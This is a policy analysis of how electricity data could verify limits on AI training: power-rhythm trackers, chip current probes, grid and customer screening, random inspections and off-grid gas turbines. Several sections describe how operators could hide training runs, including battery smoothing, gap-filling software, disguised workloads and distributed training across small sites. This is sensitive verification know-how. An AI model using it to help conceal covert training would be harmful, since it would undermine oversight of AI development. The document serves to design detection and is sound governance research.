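Chip counts suggest that AI's share of data-center electricity is probably now above 20%, up from the 2024 estimate of less than 20% that Scher and Thiergart cite. *How to Catch a GPU* gives Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each drew 1 kW all year, they would use 177 billion kWh, not counting cooling. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a total of about 415 billion kWh for all the world's data centers in 2024, and the chips would account for more than 40% of that. The comparison is rough, because the chip count is more recent than the electricity total and many chips run only part of the time.

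A worldwide average is no guide to AI's share of electricity use at a single site. On the 100 MW campus, AI servers used 78% of the electricity that reached computing equipment in June. A neighboring campus with the same total consumption could have no AI servers.

### What totals and hourly readings can show

An annual or monthly electricity total is the weakest evidence of what servers were doing. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared computation could go undetected if a verifier had a perfect meter but used only the total energy. Because the energy per operation varies, the verifier has to accept a range of totals as consistent with an honest declaration, and undeclared work can fit inside that range.

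β is the undeclared computation that the meter cannot rule out, divided by the most computation the chips could have done in the declared number format. Measurements on Nvidia's A100, an older chip, gave a worst case of 1.16. β can exceed 1 because undeclared work might use a faster format than the declared work. The worst case may be impossible to reach in practice, but tests did reach 0.41.

With the strictest extra conditions, including a verifier who could rerun the declared work, β fell to 0.059. If that fraction applied to the campus's 48,000 H100s, a month's undeclared work could still total 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times the limit the draft superintelligence agreement sets for a training run.

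Hourly readings also show the daily and weekly pattern of electricity use. Vercellino and colleagues recorded the power of H100 servers every tenth of a second while the servers trained, fine-tuned and ran models. They then simulated a year of power use at two data centers, using records of when people submit jobs and questions. One was a 10 MW site where customers train and fine-tune models, and the other was a 1 MW site that answers users' questions.

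The load at the question-answering site rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was lower at weekends. The training site also had a daily pattern, because its customers submitted more jobs during the day. Both patterns flattened when the servers were in use 80% of the time on average. The load factor did not distinguish the sites either. At 40% use it was about 0.49 for both, and at 80% use it was 0.81 at one and 0.83 at the other.

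The simulated training site ran thousands of small jobs a day, but the power use of a single training run that filled a campus for weeks would probably look flat from hour to hour, much like a smelter's. Hourly readings are more useful for dating changes in load. If an operator declares that a training run began on 3 June, inspectors can check whether the load rose that day.

### Why training has a rhythm

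Large training runs are much easier to recognize when power is measured several times a second. In each training step, thousands of chips each process part of a batch of data, then exchange results so that they all update the model in the same way before the next batch. The chips draw much more power while computing than while waiting for the exchange. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for training servers, reports that an H100's power can fall by 80% within milliseconds. Because the chips work in sync, the whole site's power rises and falls with them, typically about once a second.

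Inference has no common rhythm of this kind. Each server constantly adds new requests and drops finished ones, and different servers work independently, so the fluctuations in their power use largely cancel out.

Utilities have already seen the training rhythm from outside a data center. Mishra, Delaree and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift*, used records from a 100 MW AI training site that the utility Dominion Energy supplies. A phasor measurement unit, a device that grid operators use to watch for disturbances, took 30 readings a second. The site's current had a cycle of 0.4 hertz (Hz), or one every 2.5 seconds. It also had a component at 0.8 Hz, as one would expect when power jumps between two levels instead of changing smoothly.

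The pattern at that site changed every few days, as operators of training clusters routinely change jobs and settings. A verifier therefore cannot record a site's pattern once and expect it to stay the same. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that the utility's engineers first mistook the 0.4 Hz cycle for a grid stability problem.

### Tracking the rhythm

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ran the most detailed test of whether a verifier could use this rhythm, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They simulated a data center in which one large training run took 90% of the AI equipment's peak power, and several smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. For comparison, they simulated the same data center with inference in place of the large run.

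The rhythm in a training run's power draw is hard to detect because it drifts. Each step ends only when the slowest chip finishes, so one overheated chip or congested network link slows the whole run. These changes in step length spread the signal over many frequencies, so a test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency misses it.

Their tracker follows the rhythm as it moves. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. The result is a grid with 36 columns and 23 rows, on which a training run appears as a bright line that may wander up or down. The tracker then finds the path across the grid with the highest score:

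V = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L₃₆ − J) / 36

Each L is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the signal's strength at the chosen frequency to the median strength in that frame. J is the total number of rows the path moves up or down. Subtracting J penalizes jumps between random peaks but still lets the path follow a slow drift. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best path without scoring every possible one. Engineers have used similar trackers in sonar, and physicists in searches for gravitational waves.

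The tracker reports training if V exceeds a threshold that only 1% of recordings without the large run would pass. That threshold was about 0.91, and one typical inference recording scored 0.73.

When the operator did not try to hide, the tracker detected at least 96% of training runs, even with the largest drift. With moderate drift, it detected all of them. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% with moderate drift.

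The tracker needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging each reading over a full second reduced detection just as much, because the high and low parts of a one-second cycle cancel out. The simulated meter had no filter to remove fast variations before sampling. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole frequency range.

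The method needs only two readings a second, and phasor measurement units take at least 30. Billing meters are far too slow, because a 15-minute reading averages about 900 cycles. Limiting a verifier's own meter to half-hourly totals would also rule out this method. As a compromise, the meter could analyze the fast readings itself and send inspectors only the score.

A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous use. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so an honest site would set off about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues combine the scores over time to reduce this. For each period they calculate p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated training-free periods that scored at least as high, and convert it into 1 / (2√p). They multiply these values together over the day and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A period that scored higher than all 5,000 would contribute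 a factor of 35, so two in a row would be enough. An ordinary period with p = 0.5 contributes 0.7, which lowers the product. On 2,000 simulated days without the large run, this method raised three false alarms.

It caught at least 87% of runs within a day when operators tried to hide their training. In small-scale training tests, the operators hardest to detect also needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result. At the lower figure, a run that would normally use 450 MWh would use about 870 MWh, making it easier to see in the electricity accounts. The tests used a model with only 30 million parameters, so the increase could be quite different for a frontier model.

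### False alarms and missed runs

These detection rates come from simulated data. The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against a real site. If real inference is more rhythmic than they assumed, the threshold is too low and honest operators will face more false alarms. The Dominion record supports the idea that the rhythm reaches the grid, but it comes from one site, and nobody has published a test of the tracker on that record.

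Other loads can produce a similar rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that trained no model, including a repeating non-AI program, a power controller switching on and off, and inference requests arriving at regular intervals. Even with seven other measurements added to the tracker's score, their classifiers labeled each of the five as training at least 97% of the time. An alarm therefore shows that something on the site has a training-like schedule, and inspectors still have to find out what it is.

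Some of these false signals should matter less at a large site. An A100's power controller produces a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz, close to the frequency of the Dominion site. But controllers on separate chips are not synchronized, so their combined signal should grow only with the square root of the number of chips. With 10,000 chips, it would be about 100 times as strong as with one, while a synchronized training signal would be 10,000 times as strong. To account for cycles that remain, the verifier could measure a facility while it does no training and keep a list of the frequencies found, as physicists do for gravitational-wave detectors.

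The opposite error is to miss training whose power swings repeat too slowly for the tracker, which looks for nothing slower than one cycle every 3.3 seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of real H100 jobs whose power swings repeated anywhere from once a second to once every tens of seconds. A verifier could search for slower swings by using longer frames. The method does not cover training whose chips do not work in step.

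The tracker also does not measure the size of a training run. If an agreement allows fine-tuning or small training runs, a rhythm in the load may come from permitted work. A banned run on 1,000 of the campus's 48,000 chips would be a much smaller part of the load than any run the researchers tried to detect.

### Sensors closer to the chips

A sensor on a single chip avoids much of this confusion because no other equipment adds to the reading. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip. They recorded training and inference with 17 language models, along with 25 non-AI conditions, including an idle chip. Training stood out mainly because power dips briefly when the chip updates the model.

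Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. The non-AI jobs in their study included cryptocurrency mining, graphics rendering and scientific computing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current while a chip did its declared work, then flagged anything that looked different.

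| Study | Sensor | Readings per second | Tested on | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Site power meter | 20 (2 is enough) | Simulated data center | At least 96% of runs detected, 1% false alarms |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip's own readings | 1 | Nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy, 3% false alarms |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one chip | 10 million | One H200 | 97% accuracy |
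| Kimpson | Current probe on one chip | 200,000 | One H200 | At least 99.9% of training periods flagged, one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work |

The results for undisguised work are similar, so the more important differences are in whom the verifier has to trust and how many sensors it needs. Rahman and Tajdari need only one reading a second because they combine nine measurements. An operator who controls the software could falsify those measurements, so their method needs tamper-proof hardware if the operator owns the chips. It also works less well on unfamiliar equipment. A classifier trained on one type of data-center chip was usually more than 90% accurate on another, but one trained on consumer chips often scored below 50% on data-center chips.

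A current probe belongs to the verifier and does not depend on the operator's software, but someone must install it beside the chip and guard it. Covering the whole campus would take 48,000 probes, though inspectors might cover a random sample instead. Fast probes also risk exposing secrets, since other researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out the design of the models running on them. The probe could be much slower than the one Gargiulo and Kulp used, because accuracy hardly changed when they kept only one reading in 256.

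Both classifiers were less accurate when training was disguised. In the hardest case Rahman and Tajdari tried, they recognized only 43% of the disguised training. Comparing a chip with its own declared work avoids having to predict every disguise. Kimpson used this approach to detect all 188 episodes of hidden training in his main test, typically within three seconds.

That method depends on a sound reference recording. When he left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, which would at least alert the verifier to the problem. If the chip was training during the reference recording, the monitor could miss later training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore need to supervise the recording. They can also periodically run a known training job to check that the alarm works, although this does not expose every faulty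 reference.

Baker and colleagues would like to predict the power pattern that a declared job should produce and compare it with the sensor readings, but they list this prediction as an unsolved research problem. Recording the pattern on the operator's own chips makes prediction unnecessary, but only for work that the operator is willing to run in front of inspectors.

### When operators smooth their power

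A training run's regular power swings may also disappear for innocent reasons. Large, regular swings can damage equipment and disturb the grid, so utilities have begun to limit them. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, an American utility, caps a site's power swings at 10 MW for frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. The campus's AI servers averaged 49 MW in June. If they all worked on one training run and their power fell by 30% in each cycle, as in the simulations, the swing would be about 15 MW, and the operator might have to reduce it.

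A limit like this would weaken the signal without removing it. A 10 MW swing is 10% of the campus's full load, while the simulated meter's noise was about 0.5% of its average reading. But operators may smooth their power draw much more than the utility requires, because a steadier draw is also easier on their own equipment.

The least intrusive way to smooth a site's power draw is to schedule jobs so that their power swings offset one another. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds, which is negligible for a job that lasts hours. This would work only at sites that run several training jobs at once.

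Batteries and capacitors can smooth the power draw of a single large run. They supply extra power while the chips compute and recharge while the chips communicate. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply that would spread a change that takes milliseconds over thirty seconds or more. A meter outside the building would then register very little of a one-second rhythm, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough energy store could hide it completely.

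Where energy storage smooths a site's power draw, a second meter between the storage and the chips would still record the rises and falls caused by training. A meter on the storage itself would also work, because the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the server racks, though, the verifier needs a meter in every rack instead of a few at the edge of the site.

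Moving the power meter next to the chips does not help when software smooths the load. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes "gap filling", in which the chips do extra work during pauses in training to keep their power steady. The chips themselves draw the extra power, so a meter next to them would also show a smoother load. Gap filling also makes computation harder to estimate, since it uses electricity without advancing the training run.

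A verifier who finds no rhythm in a site's power use therefore cannot conclude that no one is training a model there. An agreement should require operators to declare any smoothing equipment or software and to say when they use it. If batteries do the smoothing, inspectors could ask for a meter between the batteries and the chips. If software does it, they could ask the operator to switch it off briefly at an agreed time, provided the utility can tolerate the swings in demand.

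## Searching the grid for undeclared AI facilities

Checks on meters and power patterns require a site that inspectors already know about, so a verifier also has to search for undeclared ones. The main objection to using electricity for this search is that a developer could spread a training run over many sites, each too small to notice. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centers. Each would hold 5,000 chips and draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. They think this is too little power to reveal a secret data center, and that a government could probably hide each one.

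A developer could split the work across several sites through distributed training, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes over the internet. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator of this method and describes sites below the monitoring threshold as "undetectable by thermal and electrical means". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to scale, large training runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade.

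Nobody has publicly shown that distributed training works at the scale these warnings assume. The largest run Rahman cites used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the draft superintelligence agreement's training limit. He extrapolates his efficiency estimates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to runs with up to 250 times as many.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that sites become much harder to detect below 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 MW. The figure comes from a single analysis of satellite images, in which a classifier found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it. A 10 MW site needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building, while a 1 MW site can use the same equipment as a hospital or hotel. Small clusters are also hard to pick out in electricity records, because millions of American businesses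 use about as much power as a 100 kW cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that 10 MW is not a proven lower limit and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Parshall argues that a search of the American grid can find much smaller facilities, down to clusters of 16 chips drawing about 26 kW. He screens customers by average load and load factor, tests whether readings further up the grid can reveal a hidden load, and calculates how many random inspections it would take to find a cluster behind a larger customer's meter. He assumes the authorities can trust the utilities' data, and he does not consider electricity generated off the grid. He says AI produced his appendices and most of his footnotes. The appendices contain most of his detail on meter tests and past utility searches, so that detail deserves more caution than the building counts and inspection totals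 in his main text.

### Screening customers

A 16-chip cluster with its own electricity account would stand out on a residential street. An average American home draws about 1.2 kW, and the transformer that serves a group of homes can often supply only 25 to 50 kW. Parshall therefore searches only the roughly 22 million commercial and industrial meters in the United States.

Average load rules out most commercial buildings. Using a federal survey from 2018, Parshall estimates that 943,000 of the 5.9 million in the United States average more than 25 kW. Load factor (average power divided by peak power) narrows the list further. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of around 0.5, while a cluster that trains day and night has one near 1. Among 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share held for all American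 buildings with that average load, about 3,700 would exceed 0.9, few enough for inspectors to visit every one.

Six buildings are a weak basis for a national estimate. The sample is mostly university and public buildings, so it provides little evidence about cold stores or telephone exchanges, which also run all night. It also leaves out buildings that average between 25 and 50 kW, the range where a single 16-chip cluster would fall. Some steady loads will come from ordinary computers, since an estimated 116,000 buildings in the federal survey had a data-center room.

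A cluster that shares a larger customer's meter is harder to find, because the customer's other equipment hides the cluster's steady load. The utility can still look for a lasting increase in the meter's energy use. Parshall tested a rule that flags a meter if its monthly use rises by at least 20% and stays that high for six months. He added a cluster's load to the records of 804 real meters. For customers whose own load was one to five times the cluster's, the rule missed 17% to 26% of clusters.

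The rule also flagged 17 meters to which Parshall had added nothing. About 1.2 million American accounts use at least as much electricity on average as a 16-chip cluster, so the same rate would produce about 26,000 false leads. Parshall's inspection totals do not include visits to check these leads.

### Customer records and privacy

For about a decade, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) searched its customers' records for homes that might be hiding indoor cannabis grows, until a court stopped it. The utility gave police more than 33,000 tips about households with high electricity use, according to Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025). Its analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain such use.

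The threshold for suspicion fell from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 kWh in 2023, according to press coverage of court filings that Parshall cites. The later figure is an average draw of 3.8 kW, about three times that of a typical home.

In September 2022, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and a law firm sued the utility and the city on behalf of an Asian American community organization and a resident. In *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD et al*, EFF alleges that police asked for the data of entire zip codes, that an analyst avoided searching a mostly white neighborhood, and that a police official removed non-Asian names from a list before passing it on.

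According to EFF, the Sacramento County Superior Court ruled that the program broke a state privacy law that bars utilities, with narrow exceptions, from disclosing residents' electricity use. My Privacy Blog's *California Court Rules SMUD Illegally Shared Customer Utility Data with Police* describes an earlier, tentative ruling against the utility but not the city, finding that the city broke no legal duty by asking for the data.

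A search for AI clusters could avoid much of this conflict by excluding homes. A 16-chip cluster uses about 19,000 kWh a month, nearly seven times Sacramento's final threshold. Parshall notes that American law protects businesses less strongly than homes against searches, and that authorities can inspect businesses with administrative warrants. The utility could screen the records itself and share only the accounts it flags, so inspectors wouldn't see the rest. This disclosure would still need a law permitting it, because SMUD also did its own searching and broke the law by sharing the results.

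The law should also set the threshold publicly. Officials will have a good reason to lower it as chips become more efficient. With the most efficient hardware Parshall considers, a cluster equivalent to 16 H100s would draw about 15 kW, which is still twelve times what the average home draws.

### Comparing feeders with customer meters

A second check looks for electricity that no customer's meter has recorded. It applies the electricity balance to feeders, the lines that carry power from local substations to customers. The United States has about 200,000 feeders.

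Scher and Thiergart's 6 MW site would be hard to miss at the feeder level. The median feeder of Portland General Electric, an Oregon utility, peaks at about 6.5 megavolt-amperes (roughly 6.5 MW), so such a site would need almost a whole feeder to itself. A 16-chip cluster would account for only about 1% of the peak load on one of the three wires that share a feeder's power.

Parshall tried the comparison on Caltech's campus network, whose meters take a reading every second. He subtracted the buildings' readings from the supply, and the remainder typically fluctuated by 4 to 5 kW. Switching on a 26 kW cluster would add five to seven times that much. But about once a day the remainder jumped by 19 to 24 kW for ordinary reasons, which is almost as much as the cluster would add.

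A public feeder would be harder to check. Its customers may number in the hundreds or thousands, and their meters usually report every 15 minutes or every hour. Less frequent readings also make the estimate of losses less accurate. Parshall cites a British study in which half-hourly data underestimated losses by 0.4% to 1% of the energy supplied. On a feeder carrying 4 MW, that would be 16 to 40 kW, about as much as the cluster itself draws.

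Even with better meters, the comparison would also miss a cluster that pays for its electricity, because the cluster's consumption appears in both the feeder reading and the customer total and so cancels out. The customer screen may find the cluster if it has its own account, but neither method reliably detects one that pays through a larger customer's meter.

Parshall also tested whether meters outside the building could pick up the rhythm of training. He added the recorded power of real training jobs to the Caltech data. His detector found the rhythm in every hour or in almost none, depending on the job, the wiring and where the power was measured. He set it to allow about one false alarm a day on each feeder, which would come to about six million a month across 200,000 feeders.

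### How a Canadian utility found stolen power

The best precedent for comparing feeders with customer meters comes from British Columbia, where cannabis growers stole electricity. Parshall, citing documents from the provincial utility, BC Hydro, reports that thefts reached about 850 million kWh a year by the early 2010s. He estimates from police records of growers' lamps that this electricity supplied roughly 3,000 to 4,800 sites. The lamps drew 20 to 32 kW per site, close to the power of a 16-chip AI cluster. Including fans and cooling raises the power per site and lowers the estimate to between 1,200 and 1,700 sites.

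BC Hydro installed smart meters and then compared their readings with those from its feeders. It had planned 30,000 measuring points on the network but settled for about 9,000, most of them on equipment it already owned. This gave it around six points per feeder, and each feeder served some 1,300 customers. Software ranked the discrepancies, and investigators confirmed electricity theft on site before the utility called the police.

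BC Hydro says its smart-meter program reduced theft by more than 80%. Customers' meters and checks on individual transformers probably caused most of the reduction. According to Parshall's appendix, theft had been falling since 2012, but the utility did not have the full feeder comparison until 2015 or later. Parshall's main text nonetheless presents the reduction as a success for monitoring from the grid.

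The growers were also stealing their electricity, which appeared as a loss and gave BC Hydro a financial reason to look for it. A company with an undeclared AI cluster could pay its bill. Chelan County, Washington, is a closer parallel because most of its unauthorized cryptocurrency miners paid for their power. The local utility looked for them partly by watching for sustained jumps in electricity use. By March 2018 it had found 28 unauthorized operations and shut down 19.

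### Ranking the leads

The screens would produce far more leads than violations, so the verifier would have to decide which to follow first. Records can settle many leads without a visit. For example, a steady 200 kW load is unsurprising if records show that the building is a cold store, but it deserves a closer look if the building is a furniture warehouse.

Inspectors should put accounts that fail several tests near the top of the list, but they should be careful about dropping those that fail only one. When Parshall required a rise in load factor as well as in energy use, the number of meters wrongly flagged fell from 17 to 4, but the stricter rule missed 46% to 69% of the clusters that the simpler one had caught.

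Utilities' inspections for electricity theft give some idea of how often visits succeed. Parshall reports that the Spanish utility Endesa made about 428,000 inspections in 2024 and found fraud in 17% of them. CenterPoint, in Texas, confirms theft on 50% to 60% of its visits. Inspectors looking for AI clusters should expect a much lower rate, since a country might have only a hundred or so, or none.

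People may also provide better leads than software. In 2013, data analysis produced 8% of the leads on theft at five British energy suppliers, while meter readers produced 26%. Few British homes had smart meters then, so data analysis would probably do better now. Still, each additional site needs people to wire it, connect it to the internet and repair its servers, and any of them could report it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* rates whistleblower programs as very useful for international verification at every cluster size down to 16 chips.

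### How many random inspections

Some clusters behind a large customer's meter will not show up in any screen. To find these, Parshall proposes visiting large customers at random. He assumes that nobody would notice a cluster that uses less than a fifth of its host's electricity, so a 16-chip cluster could be hidden at any site that draws at least 128 kW on average. He estimates that the United States has about 235,000 such sites.

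Suppose that S of N possible hosts have a cluster, and that inspectors visit k hosts at random without repeating any. The chance that they visit a particular cluster's host is k/N. If a visit there finds the cluster with probability d, the cluster escapes with probability 1 − dk/N. All S clusters therefore escape with a probability of about

(1 − dk/N)^S

If inspectors want a probability g of finding at least one cluster, they set this expression equal to 1 − g and solve for the number of visits:

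k = (N / d) × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)]

Parshall assumes that a training run uses 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed and lasts at most about two years, because a longer run would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips and methods. In two years, a cluster of 16 H100s can do about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 124 clusters, or 131 once he includes the inefficiency of distributed training. For a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster, if inspectors never miss one they visit, the bracket is 1 − 0.05^(1/131), or 0.0226. Multiplying by 235,000 gives about 5,300 visits over the two years, or 2,650 a year. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, makes about 30,000 visits a year.

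A smaller training run is harder to detect because there are fewer clusters to find. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13 clusters, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year.

| Training run | 16-chip clusters needed | Visits a year if every visit succeeds | If half of visits succeed | If inspectors do not know the clusters' size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,100 | 48,200 | 40,000 |
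| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,650 | 5,300 | 6,750 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 530 | 800 |

All the figures are for a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years. The last column again assumes that every visit succeeds. Its figures are higher than the basic count because inspectors have to cover clusters of 16 to 2,048 chips.

Larger clusters are easier to find because few customers use enough electricity to hide them. A cluster of 2,048 chips draws about 3.3 MW, and Parshall's figures imply that only about 700 American sites use at least five times as much. Inspectors could visit nearly all of these sites in two years at 330 a year. Even fewer sites could hide Scher and Thiergart's clusters of 5,000 chips.

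Parshall takes his 95% target from the point of view of someone considering a violation. A developer who weighs the risks rationally will go ahead only if

probability of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty)

At a 95% chance of detection, the gain from cheating would have to be more than 19 times the penalty to justify the risk. A developer who expects enormous benefits from a forbidden model might still take that risk, and inspectors would then need a higher detection target. Raising the target from 95% to 99% takes roughly 1.4 times as many visits.

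Finishing a training run sooner would do little to help a developer avoid detection. A run completed in six months would need about four times as many clusters, and inspectors would have a quarter of the time to find one. They would still have to make about 2,700 visits a year to catch a 10²⁶ FLOP run, according to the formula.

### Less favorable cases

The number of inspections needed is most sensitive to the number of clusters, which depends on how well distributed training works. For a 10²⁶ FLOP run, Rahman estimates 4,706 clusters of 16 chips, 36 times as many as Parshall. Rahman assumes a connection a tenth as fast and less memory per cluster, and Parshall also changed how the simulator penalizes combining many copies of a model. With Rahman's estimate, about 75 random visits a year would be enough. At the same connection speed, their estimates for a 10²⁵ FLOP run are much closer, with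 16 clusters from Rahman and 13 to 15 from Parshall. The inspection count for this smaller run is therefore more dependable, though less encouraging.

Parshall's published counts start at 10²⁵ FLOP, but the draft superintelligence agreement bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. By Rahman's estimate, two 16-chip clusters could exceed that limit within two years. In that case, even if every visit succeeds, the formula gives about 91,000 visits a year, three times as many as OSHA makes. Random inspections are therefore practical for catching large training runs but not for enforcing the draft's limit.

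Visits can fail if an operator has disguised or moved the equipment, or if the inspector overlooks it. Nobody has measured how often this would happen. If half of visits failed, inspectors would need to make twice as many. The formula also assumes that visits are independent, but if one inspector missed a well-hidden cluster, the next would probably miss it too.

Parshall's basic count also assumes that screening catches every cluster that uses more than a fifth of its host's electricity. In his test, the 20% rule missed many of these clusters. Adding the missed clusters' hosts to the pool multiplies the count by 1.9 for 16-chip clusters. If half of visits also failed, inspectors would need to make about 10,000 visits a year for the 10²⁶ FLOP run and about 92,000 for the 10²⁵ FLOP run.

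Parshall also excludes data centers and cryptocurrency mines from the pool of hosts because he expects them to be declared and inspected separately. His search would therefore miss a cluster inside a declared data center.

Trust in the data matters most if the violator is a government. Scher and Thiergart worry about a state that hides its own clusters, while Parshall is mainly concerned with private developers. His method could help American authorities find an illegal cluster in Ohio, but it would give China little assurance about the United States, because the American government could alter the customer list or keep inspectors out of a military base. Foreign inspectors could draw their own random sample, but only from sites they knew about and had permission to enter.

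Inspectors might also find a cluster but be unable to show that it broke any rule. Parshall chose 16 chips because that is the largest cluster an owner may leave unregistered under the draft agreement, so a university or a small company could legally own one of that size. To prove a violation, inspectors would have to show that the cluster's chips were working with others elsewhere, and Rahman doubts that a regulator could always do so.

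## Accounting for electricity generated off the grid

Searching utility records works only if a data center buys its electricity. An operator with its own power plant is both seller and customer, so no outside company has a meter on the supply or loses money when a reading is too low. The electricity balance at a declared site has the same problem, because the operator also makes the upstream measurement.

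A verifier can underestimate the power use of a site that combines grid supply with on-site generation, even when the utility's meter is accurate. If the 100 MW campus kept its grid connection and added 50 MW of gas turbines, its revenue meters would still show at most 100 MW. At full load, the readings would omit a third of the site's power.

### How much AI power bypasses the utility

Most AI data centers still connect to the grid, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026). But the largest one operating in the United States, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, gets its power from a private gas plant. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site held roughly 770,000 AI chips in July 2026 and needed nearly 1 gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) for computing.

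They also cite data centers approaching 5 GW that are under development, and about 140 GW of newly announced turbine capacity in the United States. The 140 GW covers turbines only, and companies may never build some of it or may sell its output to other customers.

Emissions better indicate present use. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) estimates that documented on-site gas generation raises the average emissions from AI data centers' electricity in Tennessee from 330 to 512 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kWh. For the average to rise that much, gas turbines must supply much of this electricity.

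Operators can also install fuel cells or small reactors, which leave different evidence. A fuel cell running on natural gas still needs a fuel supply but emits very little nitrogen oxide. A reactor needs no pipeline, but in most countries its uranium would come under IAEA safeguards.

American policy encourages companies to supply their own power. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure*, President Trump and technology executives signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March 2026, under which the companies are to pay for the electricity their new data centers need. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten warn that "bring your own generation" policies may make off-grid supply normal.

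Federal regulators are also changing the rules for power plants that share a site with a large customer. In December 2025, according to AI Now Institute's *Oversight*, they found the PJM grid's rules unclear and inconsistent and told the grid's operator to write transparent ones. Clear rules would make such projects easier to plan. The law that Trump signed in December 2026 makes some data centers responsible for grid costs, which may give them another reason to generate their own power. The sales reports that the law requires from utilities will not include that electricity.

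### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, now part of SpaceX, began converting a former factory in Memphis into its Colossus 1 data center in 2024. By 12 June that year, it had installed at least 16 gas turbines with a capacity of 105 MW, according to a letter to Elon Musk from Representative Frank Pallone (2026).

Aerial photographs later showed many more turbines at the site, with 35 visible by April 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Local officials said that only 15 were running. Ordinary photographs could not establish how many were running, but thermal cameras show which exhausts are hot. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), an environmental group, reported that its thermal images showed nearly all 35 turbines running. The Guardian counted 33 giving off heat, according to the software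 developer Simon Willison.

The Federation of American Scientists says that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, while the Southern Environmental Law Center says it had no permits. Willison quotes an argument in xAI's favor, made at a webinar, that temporary sources need no permit for up to 364 days.

By May 2025, Colossus 1 was drawing 150 MW from the grid. The Greater Memphis Chamber announced in *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* that about half of the operating turbines would stay to power the second phase of chips until a new substation opened, which the Chamber expected to happen that fall. Until then, the utility's records would not have included the electricity used for much of the computing at the site. By July, xAI had approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

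The company had meanwhile begun placing turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply Colossus 2, about 1.5 km away across the state line. A subsidiary, MZX Tech, runs the plant. A verifier who searched Tennessee records for the data center's owner and address would not find the power plant, because it is in the subsidiary's name and regulated by Mississippi.

By the end of 2025 the company had brought in 27 turbines, still mounted on trailers, with a combined capacity of nearly 500 MW. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* states that they ran without the permits the Clean Air Act requires, and that the federal Environmental Protection Agency had taken no action. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* published thermal drone footage of the turbines running. The NAACP, a civil rights organization,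 complained that the draft permit for a permanent plant did not mention the 27 turbines already there.

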